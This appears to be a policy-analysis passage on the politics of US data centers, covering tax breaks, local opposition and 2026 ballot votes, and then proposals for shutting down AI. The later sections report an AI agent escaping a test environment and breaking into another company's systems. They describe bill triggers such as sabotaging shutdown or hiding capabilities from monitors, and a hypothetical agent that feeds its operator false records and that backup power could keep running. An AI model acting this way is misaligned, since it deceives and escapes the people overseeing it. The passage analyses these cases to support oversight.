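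Some of the strongest local support for the exemption came from places that are still hoping for data centers. Peake said of the data centers, "We will take them." The mayor of Danville, a small city near the North Carolina border, wrote to the negotiators that his region had "waited a long time for an opportunity like this". STACK, a data center operator, has proposed a $73 billion campus nearby with 2,050 jobs and says it will not build without the exemption, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*.

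This makes sense if the exemption matters most in places with less else to attract data centers. Northern Virginia already has fast network connections and many customers. Prince William County raised its tax rate on data center computers by 22 percent between 2024 and 2026, and 17 more buildings were under construction at the end of 2025. A rural county has less to offer, so it relies more on the tax break. The Superconducting Super Collider also had its widest support while many states could still hope to host it.

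### Why the exemption survived

The exemption's defenders had a procedural advantage because ending it before 2035 required a new law, which either the House or the governor could probably have blocked. The Senate had some leverage because the state needed a new budget by July 1. It could not force a repeal, but it could get concessions from the other side in exchange for avoiding a state government shutdown. The Senate would not have had this leverage with a separate repeal bill, which the House could have ignored.

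Scott, Torian and Spanberger mainly cited the state's business reputation and competition from other states. Torian warned that companies would question Virginia's reliability, and Scott said Texas and others "want to have what we have". These arguments would appeal to legislators anywhere in the state, which helps explain why Scott, a speaker from Portsmouth, would make them. Companies could plausibly take new projects elsewhere, though they have an incentive to exaggerate that threat.

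It may also weaken if other states cut their own tax breaks. About 38 to 40 states offer them. CBPP, a think tank that studies government budgets, counted at least 25 states introducing bills in 2026 to restrict or repeal such subsidies. Eight passed them, but only Maine repealed its subsidies completely. Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers in July, and its governor now wants to end the rest (Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

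The companies' agreements with the state allow the legislature to change the terms, so contracts were probably a smaller obstacle than the talk of broken promises suggests. Richard Stuart, the Republican senator from King George, said that "one General Assembly can't bind another". Amazon's case is less clear because it negotiated its own grant agreement with the state expecting to get the extension to 2040. JLARC warned in 2024 that denying Amazon the extension could lead to legal challenges.

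A dispute in Stuart's home county suggests that local governments may face greater legal risk. King George County had zoned land for an Amazon project and signed an agreement with the company in 2023. A new majority took over the county board in January 2024 and voted to renegotiate the agreement. The county later threatened to rezone part of the site, where Amazon had paid $169 million for more than 800 acres. In 2025 Amazon sued the county for refusing to confirm its right to build under the earlier zoning. Stuart became the county's attorney at the meeting where the new board reopened the deal. He now says his 2023 vote for the longer exemption was probably his worst.

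Lobbying is harder to assess, because the companies and legislators who met in March would not say what they had discussed. The exemption's few large beneficiaries fit Olson's account of successful lobbies, and the industry will pay up to $1.2 billion over two years, close to the $1.1 billion it offered and below the budget chairs' target of $1.6 billion. But it did not get the five-year extension it wanted in return, and the Data Center Coalition condemned the new tax. By 2026 the exemption had also lost the obscurity that protects many tax breaks, with Lucas holding town halls about it across the state.

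Counties' dependence on data centers probably mattered less in this dispute than it would in a closure. Repeal would have left the existing buildings and their property taxes in place, so Loudoun's politicians could support it without giving up most of the county's $1.2 billion in data center revenue. If the data centers closed, other taxpayers would have to pay about 80 percent more in local taxes to replace the lost revenue in Loudoun, and almost 40 percent more in Prince William.

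## Where American AI data centers are being built, and who opposes them

More than 2,500 data centers operate in 373 of the 435 US congressional districts, and companies are planning or building about 1,500 more in 232 districts, split nearly evenly between the parties. These figures come from a POLITICO analysis also published as Business Insider's *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026). The operating sites are in almost as many districts as Northrop claimed for the B-2 bomber, and the new ones alone are in more than the 218 districts that make a House majority. This reach has not been enough to protect the industry. By the end of 2026, voters had sided against data centers in almost every local ballot on the subject.

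### What the map counts

The district counts are only a rough guide. POLITICO used a commercial database, Data Center Map, that relies partly on companies to submit their own information. The analysis also leaves out government-owned facilities and any site that its journalists could not assign to a single district. The Pew Research Center used the same database about two months earlier and found more than 3,000 operating data centers (Seets and Radde, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, 2026). Axios reported over 4,000 operating and nearly 3,000 on the way (*America's data center growth hot spots, mapped*, 2025). For Virginia, Axios listed 595 future sites and Pew listed 287.

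Data centers are also less evenly spread than the district count suggests. By Pew's figures, just over half of all planned sites are in Virginia, Texas, Georgia, Illinois and Arizona, which together have only ten senators. Nine in ten data centers are within five miles of another one.

Pew found that 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. It also found that 39 percent of planned data centers are in counties that have no data centers today. The rural share depends on how "rural" is defined and which database is used, as The Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, pointed out. The shift to rural areas would matter politically if Thorpe's finding about rural military contracts also applies to data centers.

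Many of the buildings on the map mainly host websites, store company records or run ordinary cloud software, rather than serve AI. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most older data centers draw 1 to 2 megawatts or less, while new requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach a gigawatt. "Hyperscale" sites, the huge facilities owned by major technology companies, are still a small share of operating data centers, but projects under way would increase their number by 74 percent.

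An order to close only the sites that train or run the most capable AI models would therefore affect far fewer than 373 districts. POLITICO gave no separate count of districts with such sites, so it is unclear whether a majority of districts have one.

### Why companies build where they do

Developers seem to choose data center sites more for electricity than to win votes in Congress. According to the research reviewed in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026), access to power matters most, followed closely by fiber-optic connections. Developers also consider water, the risk of natural disasters, land prices, tax incentives and how quickly they can get permits.

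The clustering of data centers is further evidence against political engineering, because a company that wanted as many congressional allies as possible would spread out its sites. Commercial needs explain the recent shift to rural areas, since a campus that covers thousands of acres and uses as much power as a city is hard to fit into a suburb.

Companies do seek political support once they have chosen a place. In August 2026, Meta announced a $1 billion fund to benefit teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it has or plans data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that "all politics is local" was especially true of AI data centers. Northrop similarly publicized its B-2 jobs once the bomber was in trouble.

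### Many construction jobs, few permanent ones

A data center employs many people for a few years during construction and relatively few afterward. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, a Brookings Institution report (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026), describes the usual pattern as a surge of construction work followed by a steady stream of tax revenue. It cites 2017 US Chamber of Commerce data showing that the economic benefits of a typical large data center fall substantially after construction.

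Contracts between developers and local governments are often confidential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten, nine of which were obtained through public records requests. The table shows six of the ten. Its job numbers are a mix of binding minimums, goals and estimates.

| Place | Permanent jobs | Payments to the community | Main local tax terms |
|---|---|---|---|
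| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | At least 15 per phase | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Marysville, Ohio | About 50 | About $1.2 million a year | No property tax on each new building for 15 years |
| El Paso, Texas | 50 | None listed | 80% rebate of city property tax |
| Warrenton, Missouri | 70 | About $79 million | Most taxes on equipment cut by 75% for at least 15 years |
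| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | 150 | About $20 million | No tax break in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | About 200 | Almost $16 million | No tax breaks |

In El Paso, city and county incentives could be worth up to $550 million across all phases of the project, spread over as long as 35 years. That is up to $11 million for each of the 50 jobs. St. Louis gave no tax breaks and expects $432 million in revenue over ten years.

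Ma's review cites studies in which counties that got their first large data center had 3.5 to 5 percent more private employment after five or six years. That is more than the permanent payrolls would suggest, probably because it includes jobs in construction and other local businesses. But the benefits were weaker or negligible in rural counties, where most of the planned sites are. Data centers may therefore be moving to the places where a large employer would have the most political influence, without becoming large employers there. Any loyalty to the industry there would have to come mainly from tax revenue.

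### Meta's site in Richland Parish

In December 2024, Meta chose Richland Parish in northeast Louisiana for a $10 billion AI data center. The parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county, has about 20,000 residents and is among the state's poorest. Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits companies, said the project would bring at least 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers at the peak.

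In July 2026 Meta increased its commitment for its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to more than $50 billion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* put the new totals at 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, which works out to about $50 million of investment per permanent job. Meta expects to reach the permanent total by 2036, the radio station KPEL reported. The campus will eventually cover more than 3,200 acres of former farmland and have 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026).

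The tax revenue arrived much sooner than the permanent jobs. Richland collected $19.3 million in sales and use taxes in the year to July 2024 and $21.3 million the next year, according to the local newspaper Richland Today. Collections then reached $42.9 million in the first nine months of the following fiscal year. Meta separately paid $22.4 million in taxes in May 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*. The $42.9 million and $22.4 million together come to more than $3,000 per resident.

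Some of the money went to teachers as bonuses of up to $50,000. Gallinaro (2026) reported in *Teachers in Richland Parish are receiving huge bonuses due to tax revenues* that one school football coach said the bonus had doubled his retirement. Probably few military bases or battery plants have rewarded local public employees so visibly and so quickly.

The windfall may not last, because it depends heavily on construction. The parish taxes materials such as concrete that builders bring in, and Scott Franklin, a director of the parish chamber of commerce, said sales tax at the current level "may be somewhat temporary". Moneywise reports that Meta is exempt from state and local sales tax on its equipment for 20 years and will get an 80 percent cut in property tax for a set number of years once the site is built. In return, it must employ at least 500 people there. Even a fifth of the normal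 property tax on a $50 billion site could be a large sum for a parish this size, so revenue should fall but not disappear.

These terms could also affect who defends the site later. Loudoun County in Virginia has a lasting reason to keep its data centers because it taxes their computers every year. A parish that waives later taxes to attract a data center, and collects most of its money during construction, has more reason to support an expansion than to keep an old building running.

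### Can tax revenue make up for few jobs?

For a congressional district, 1,000 jobs is not many. Buddy Carter of Georgia voted to cut the clean energy credits even though his district had more than 4,000 jobs linked to them. Based on jobs alone, most data centers should have weaker defenders than the battery plants did.

A data center's taxes can benefit far more people than its payroll, through schools, roads and lower taxes on homes. But Goetzel and colleagues argue that residents mostly cannot see how much tax a data center pays or how their government spends it. County officials, school administrators and others whose budgets depend on the money do know. They are organized and well connected locally, so they may be effective in a dispute with a state legislature, but they are less useful to a member of Congress who needs several hundred thousand voters to notice the benefit.

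Some developers promise money to specific public services, which makes the benefit easier to see. In Warrenton, the agreement would give $45 million to the county sheriff's department and $30 million to the emergency services board, each over up to 15 years. A sheriff seeking reelection would be a difficult opponent for anyone trying to close the site. The developer can easily afford these payments, so they may be a cheaper way to gain defenders than creating jobs.

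### Unions, utilities and lenders

Building trades unions are probably the industry's best-organized allies among workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that some of them supported data centers for the construction jobs, which divided Democrats. In St. Louis, the developer has a separate labor agreement with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. But these workers gain mostly from new buildings, so they have a strong interest in opposing a construction ban. They have less interest in keeping a finished site open, though refitting it would give them some work.

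A utility commits for longer, since the power plants it may build for one customer last for decades. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy needs state regulators to approve its plan to power Meta's campus, with a vote due in December 2026. Commissioner Davante Lewis said that not many people had asked him to vote for the plan, while opposition from landowners and environmentalists was growing, according to Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*.

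If other customers would have to pay for a data center's power plants after it closed early, even people who had opposed the data center might want it to stay open. Rules that make the company pay for its own power would remove that reason. Seven large technology companies have signed President Trump's non-binding "ratepayer-protection pledge", agreeing to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need. The pledge is meant to calm opposition to construction, but if companies kept to it, it would also make sites easier to close.

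Lenders and landlords could lose the most money. Axios cited a Financial Times finding that six of the largest data center companies had about $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments, much of it tied to AI infrastructure, and about the same amount in lease obligations. A company ordered to close a site might still owe rent on it, and the landlord's lenders would worry about getting repaid.

These defenders can live far from the data centers. A pension fund in Oregon can lose money when a data center in Texas closes, so its members have an interest in the outcome. The cost of a closure may therefore be spread more widely than the sites are. But most savers would belong to a large, unorganized group, which Olson expected to stay quiet, so the banks and the landlords would probably do the lobbying.

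Business Insider reported that candidates who criticize data centers too strongly risk losing the technology lobby's support or attracting its opposition. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant, said candidates are "between a rock and a hard place" because voters distrust the companies paying for many campaigns.

### The opposition in 2026

The Gallup survey found in March that most Americans do not want a data center near them. A summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition had risen 12 percentage points since February and March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a June poll by Echelon Insights, 27 percent of voters said they would support a data center in their community, fewer than supported any other project in the poll, including a nuclear power plant.

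Living near a data center does not seem to change people's opinions of data centers much. Pew surveyed 8,512 adults in January and found that those within five miles of an operating or planned data center had similar views to everyone else about data centers' effects on jobs, energy costs and the environment. If local benefits were winning residents' support, people nearby should have been more positive. This evidence is fairly weak, because 38 percent of Americans live that close to an operating data center and many may never have noticed it. A survey of places like Richland Parish or Loudoun County would be more informative.

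Local governments reacted quickly. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, 33 of them from 2026. Of the 42, 14 were moratoriums, which pause approvals while officials write new rules, and 23 were zoning ordinances. The collection is not exhaustive. In interviews, local officials and others said that earlier complaints were about noise, air pollution or a site's distance from homes, but that in the past six to twelve months these had broadened into opposition to data centers in general.

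In June, Monterey Park, California, became the first US city to ban data centers by popular vote, with 86 percent in favor. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. It pauses for up to a year new environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after objecting to its effect on a particular project. This is a small example of a local interest blocking a statewide restriction, and one site was enough because the governor could stop the bill alone.

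Opponents have also stopped individual projects, though there is no reliable national total. In Wisconsin, developers canceled four proposals and paused another after local protests, according to Healthy Climate Wisconsin, a public health group. Some of these projects might have failed anyway. Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that opponents do best against speculative, early-stage proposals that were already fairly unlikely to go ahead. Well-funded projects with advanced plans can often overcome resistance. In Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, officials voted to reject a facility backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the town settled, allowing construction to begin.

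On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to the classification in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result | Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban on data centers | 5 |
| Approved | Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
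| Approved | Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantee rules | 5 |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Defeated | Rezoning or other permission for development | 6 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Nine of the 40 results against data centers were advisory. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and that four of those concerned separate pieces of land in one city. Places with a heated dispute are more likely to hold a vote, so the results overstate how hostile the average town is. But voters had also favored limits in all six local votes earlier in the year, and selection alone does not easily explain a near-unanimous result. Mahoney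 (2026) attributed the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Two more votes in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, are due in December.

One of the earlier votes was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI has a campus that it says will bring more than 1,000 long-term jobs. Two-thirds of voters there decided that the city must get their approval before offering a data center developer any more tax incentives, but they did not try to remove the campus.

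### Candidates in host districts

*Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reported that companies were planning or building data centers in 40 of the 69 most competitive House districts before the 2026 elections. When POLITICO looked in June, every congressional or gubernatorial ad about data centers that the tracking firm AdImpact had found was critical of them. Most of the ads attacked Republicans for supporting the industry. This is not what we would expect if new sites turned representatives into allies, because many candidates in these districts should then have defended the industry.

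POLITICO also asked the ten House members from the competitive districts with the most planned data centers where they stood on regulation. Six replied, and even the most supportive said consumers needed protection. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican with 33 data centers in his district and 31 more planned, called his state a "model" for AI leadership but said voters were right to be cautious about higher bills and "sweetheart deals". Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, did not want any data centers in his district and suggested that more rural parts of the state would suit them better.

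Many candidates for statewide office moved further against data centers. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* reported that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", now wanted to restrict data centers in rural communities and end the industry's tax incentives. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new conditions on them after his Republican opponent accused him of "rolling out the red carpet". In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran ads attacking his Democratic opponent as "data center David Crowley".

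Ohio's Senate race was the most prominent test. Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads that called Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and he won. Ohio had more than 200 operating data centers, and in an October poll 71 percent of residents favored a temporary ban on new ones. Democrats gained over 260 state legislative seats across the country that day, so Brown might have won without the issue. Before the election, the Republican Senate campaign committee privately warned AI companies that a Husted defeat could weaken support for data centers nationwide.

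Unlike the clean energy credits, data centers have opponents in both parties and a president who wants more of them. A federal law against them would therefore be hard to pass, but local restrictions would not.

Many investors expect much of the hostility to fade after the midterms, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. One Wall Street executive said that "capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election". These investors also say that enough states remain where companies can build new projects or expand old ones.

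### Refusing a new site and closing a working one

Nearly all of this opposition is to proposed data centers. New York's order pauses new permits, and none of the November measures that Bonatesta described would close an operating data center. Unlike refusing a proposal, which only forgoes future revenue, closing a working site forces a town to replace revenue it already spends. So although the ballot results are good evidence that Americans dislike new data centers, they are weak evidence that voters would shut existing ones.

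Some agreements make it harder for a local government to change its mind later. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances that the city passes after approving the project apply to the developer only if it accepts them. Frederick County, Maryland, agreed to freeze its zoning laws during construction in exchange for more than $110 million, including money for schools, parks and a fire engine. These terms reduce what the local government can do alone, but they do not prevent a state or the federal government from closing a data center.

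Past closures offer little evidence about whether a government could force a private company to close a large data center that a county depends on. Federal agencies have closed thousands of their own data centers since 2010, when the government began a program to consolidate them. But many of those were server rooms in office buildings, and the agencies were closing their own property to save money. Despite these closures, several people whom the Federation of American Scientists interviewed said they knew of no data center that had stopped operating or been formally decommissioned.

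The interviews suggest that local officials have almost no experience closing large data centers. The Federation of American Scientists describes the closure terms in most agreements and ordinances as "theoretical to date". The St. Louis agreement, for instance, requires a decommissioning plan only if the site has been vacant for over a year.

If hostile towns turn data centers away, companies may build them instead in towns that want them or need the money too much to refuse. Fewer places would then have a stake in AI infrastructure, but those places would be more willing hosts and probably more dependent on it, like the small cities around the missile bases. By Thorpe's account, that could make existing sites harder to close even as the industry becomes less popular nationally.

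### Data centers on federal land

The government can be the landlord of private data centers built on federal land, which gives it a power over them that it normally lacks. The Department of Energy has nominated sixteen locations for data centers on its national laboratories' land, according to Goetzel and colleagues. It wants to partner with companies that would share some of their computing power with the laboratories' researchers. The military is also making land available, and the data center company CyrusOne has a conditional project on Army land near Dugway, Utah. Schneier and Sanders think the Trump administration is willing to use federal land and override state objections to get AI infrastructure built.

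A military lease can make a site easy to close. Section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code lets the military departments lease land that they do not currently need but do not want to sell. A lease can normally last no more than five years, and it must let the department revoke it at any time. On those terms, a secretary could remove a data center without a vote in Congress, much as McNamara closed bases in the 1960s.

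The same section lets the secretary waive both limits by finding that a longer lease, or one without the right to revoke, will "promote the national defense or be in the public interest". Developers have good reason to ask for both waivers, because few lenders would finance a building worth billions of dollars on land that the government could take back at any time. The department therefore has the most control over how the lease can end before it signs, when it is also most eager to attract a tenant. If it gives up the right to revoke, a later secretary who wants the site closed would have to rely on other terms in the lease, negotiate with the tenant or find another legal power.

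The section does not cover the Department of Energy, which leases its land under other laws. It lets state and local governments tax a tenant's interest in military land, so a nearby county could still come to depend on the revenue. The county's representatives could then press the military department to keep the lease, but unless Congress changed the law, they could not stop a secretary who had kept the right to revoke it.

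## Laws and bills on shutting down AI and clearing its sites

A government that wants to shut down AI may lack a reliable way to stop the system, the legal power to order a shutdown, the money to clear the site afterward, or enough votes to go ahead. The table shows which of these obstacles each rule reduces. The nuclear and banking rules are precedents from other industries.

| Rule | Status | What it would stop or clear | Obstacle it reduces |
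|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | An AI model | Technical and legal |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024 | One AI system in use | Technical |
| Texas SB 6 | Law since June 2025 | Grid power to a large site, temporarily | Technical and legal |
| Closure bonds | State and local rules | An abandoned site | Financial |
| Nuclear decommissioning funds | Federal rule | A closed reactor | Financial |
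| Bank resolution plans | Federal law since 2010 | A failing bank | Legal and financial |

### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, shortly after an AI agent escaped a company's test environment and broke into another company's systems. Developers of the most powerful models have no legal duty to keep a working way to intervene, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

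The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system and offers it to others, if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

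Under these tests, the bill does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year, so if the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill might not cover it until the following January. The secretary could probably close both gaps when updating the definitions. The bill does not cover a landlord that rents space to an AI company unless the landlord also operates the model.

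The bill would require a company it covers to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

Of the four kinds of shutdown, the bill deals only with stopping a model, which seldom costs a district any jobs.

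### Who could order a shutdown, and when

The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
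- The system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

Three of the four require no actual harm, so the secretary could sometimes act early. The definition of loss of control is also so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

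In other ways the triggers are narrow. The secretary could not issue an order merely because an incident seemed likely, and nothing that happens during structured testing counts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the breach behind the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agent reached another company's computers, but the bill would still not cover a model that only its developer could use.

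A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must show to have it lifted.

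Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defiance would make no financial sense. But one that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford the fine. For the largest companies, the bigger threat is probably that the attorney general could ask a federal court to enforce the law.

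Congress would receive a report on each order but would not vote on it. Members who objected would be in much the same position as members whose constituencies lost military bases in the 1960s.

### Prospects and critics

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it to pass before this Congress ended in early January. If it did not pass by then, he would have to introduce it again.

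The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill from the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down in an emergency (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it in September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

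Kennedy's state, Louisiana, hosts Meta's Richland Parish campus, and Moran's state, Texas, is among those with the most planned data centers. The two would be unlikely sponsors if legislators thought that a power to stop models threatened local sites. Two legislators are weak evidence, but their support fits the expectation that stopping a model provokes less local opposition than closing a data center.

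The executive branch has already taken models offline without such a law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it. Lieu similarly argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that had no defined thresholds and "no graduated options". If so, the bill's main legal effect would be to regulate a power that the government can already use in some cases.

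Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who would trigger one, because it names one official. It is less clear about what would be turned off, because it does not define "shut down", which could mean withdrawing a public service or stopping every copy of the model, including those the company uses itself. The bill lists the triggers for a shutdown, but its definition of loss of control leaves the secretary a lot of discretion.

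An opinion article in CyberScoop makes a different objection, that the bill would deliberately build a point of failure into technology that banks and other essential services rely on. An attacker who gained control of the shutdown mechanism could turn off a service that millions of people use. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. Companies can already switch off the models they host, so the added danger would depend on how many more people could trigger a shutdown.

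Bill Gates thinks discussion of shutting down AI is premature. According to Giella, he prefers mandatory monitoring because AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown. But monitoring and shutdown are complementary, since an operator who sees a problem still needs a way to stop it.

The bill also relies heavily on one company being able to stop the system. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches* that someone could intervene at many levels, from a single user account or chip to a network or an entire data center, and that different organizations control these levels. Stopping an agent that has escaped onto other computers might require several of these organizations to act together. Officials would first have to find the source of the problem, choose the least disruptive way to stop it and contact whoever controlled that method.

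### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act gives the people who use an AI system the power to stop it. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that a person can oversee them while they are in use and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether people qualify for loans, and some police work.

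Article 14 is a design rule with no revenue threshold, and nobody has to establish that an incident has occurred before pressing the stop button. It also affects much less than Lieu's bill would. An employer that stops a hiring tool leaves the underlying model available to everyone else, so Article 14 is of little help against a model that is dangerous in general. Article 93 is closer to Lieu's bill because it lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

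Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. On that timetable, a company could sell a high-risk system for another year or more before it had to include the stop function.

### Cutting off the electricity

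Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that if a company could not or would not stop its model, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to its facility quickly. They treat cutting power as the last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise. The earlier steps are detecting the problem, revoking the system's access to networks, shutting down the model, closing the facility and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

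In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The agent breaks into hundreds of organizations and feeds the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer cannot stop the agent because the license gives it no control over the firm's version or the computers running it.

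The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much here. The firm would probably earn too little to meet the revenue test. The developer might meet it but could not reach the copy. Officials might also have to search many sites, because even small ones could run the agent.

Even after officials find the right building, cutting its grid connection might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues note that on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost grid power in two recent events. They think a court order is a more realistic way to compel a shutdown, though it would take time. They also think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

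Texas has done more than most governments to make large electricity users easy to disconnect. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, generally applies to sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the state's grid operator orders emergency blackouts. The law also allows the grid operator to tell sites with large backup generators to use them or reduce their demand.

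The law solves part of the technical problem and gives officials clear legal authority to disconnect data centers, but only when the grid is short of power. They can't use it to disconnect a data center because of the model inside it. A data center that switches to its own generators relieves the grid but keeps every model running. To stop a model, officials would also need to control the generators.

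SB 6 also shows that a state eager for data centers can impose an emergency cutoff on them. Texas had little local interest to overcome, because the interruptions are temporary and taking a large data center offline leaves more power for residents' homes.

### Money to clear a site

Local governments worry more about empty buildings than about dangerous models. Some now want data center developers to provide a decommissioning plan and financial assurance, meaning money or a guarantee set aside to pay for closing and clearing the site. These terms are largely untested, and some, such as St. Louis's, take effect only after a site has stood vacant.

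Wind and solar farms have had to post closure bonds for longer, so their rules are a better guide to how a bond works. The table compares two state laws from 2019.

| | Texas law on wind farms | Virginia law on solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The landowner, through the lease | The local government, through an agreement that it must require before approval |
| Trigger | The company's duty under the lease to remove its equipment | The developer misses the agreed deadline for removal, and the local government may then enter and do the work |
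| Cost estimate | By an independent engineer, updated by year 10 and then at least every five years | By a licensed engineer whom the developer hires and the local government approves |
| Salvage value | Reduces the security, except for any value pledged to lenders | May reduce the security |
| Security | A bond, letter of credit, guarantee from a creditworthy parent company, or another form the landowner accepts | Cash, a bond, a letter of credit or a parent company guarantee |
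| Deadline for the security | When the lease ends or ten years after operations begin, whichever is earlier | Set during local approval |

The way a law treats salvage can greatly change how much security a company must provide. If removing the equipment would cost $10 million and the scrap would sell for $8 million, the company would need to provide only $2 million. If it had pledged $5 million of the equipment's value to a bank, Texas would count only the other $3 million, and the security would rise to $7 million. This matters for data centers because computer chips are expensive when new but lose value quickly, and lenders often have a claim on them. A salvage estimate made when a site opens could be far too high ten years later.

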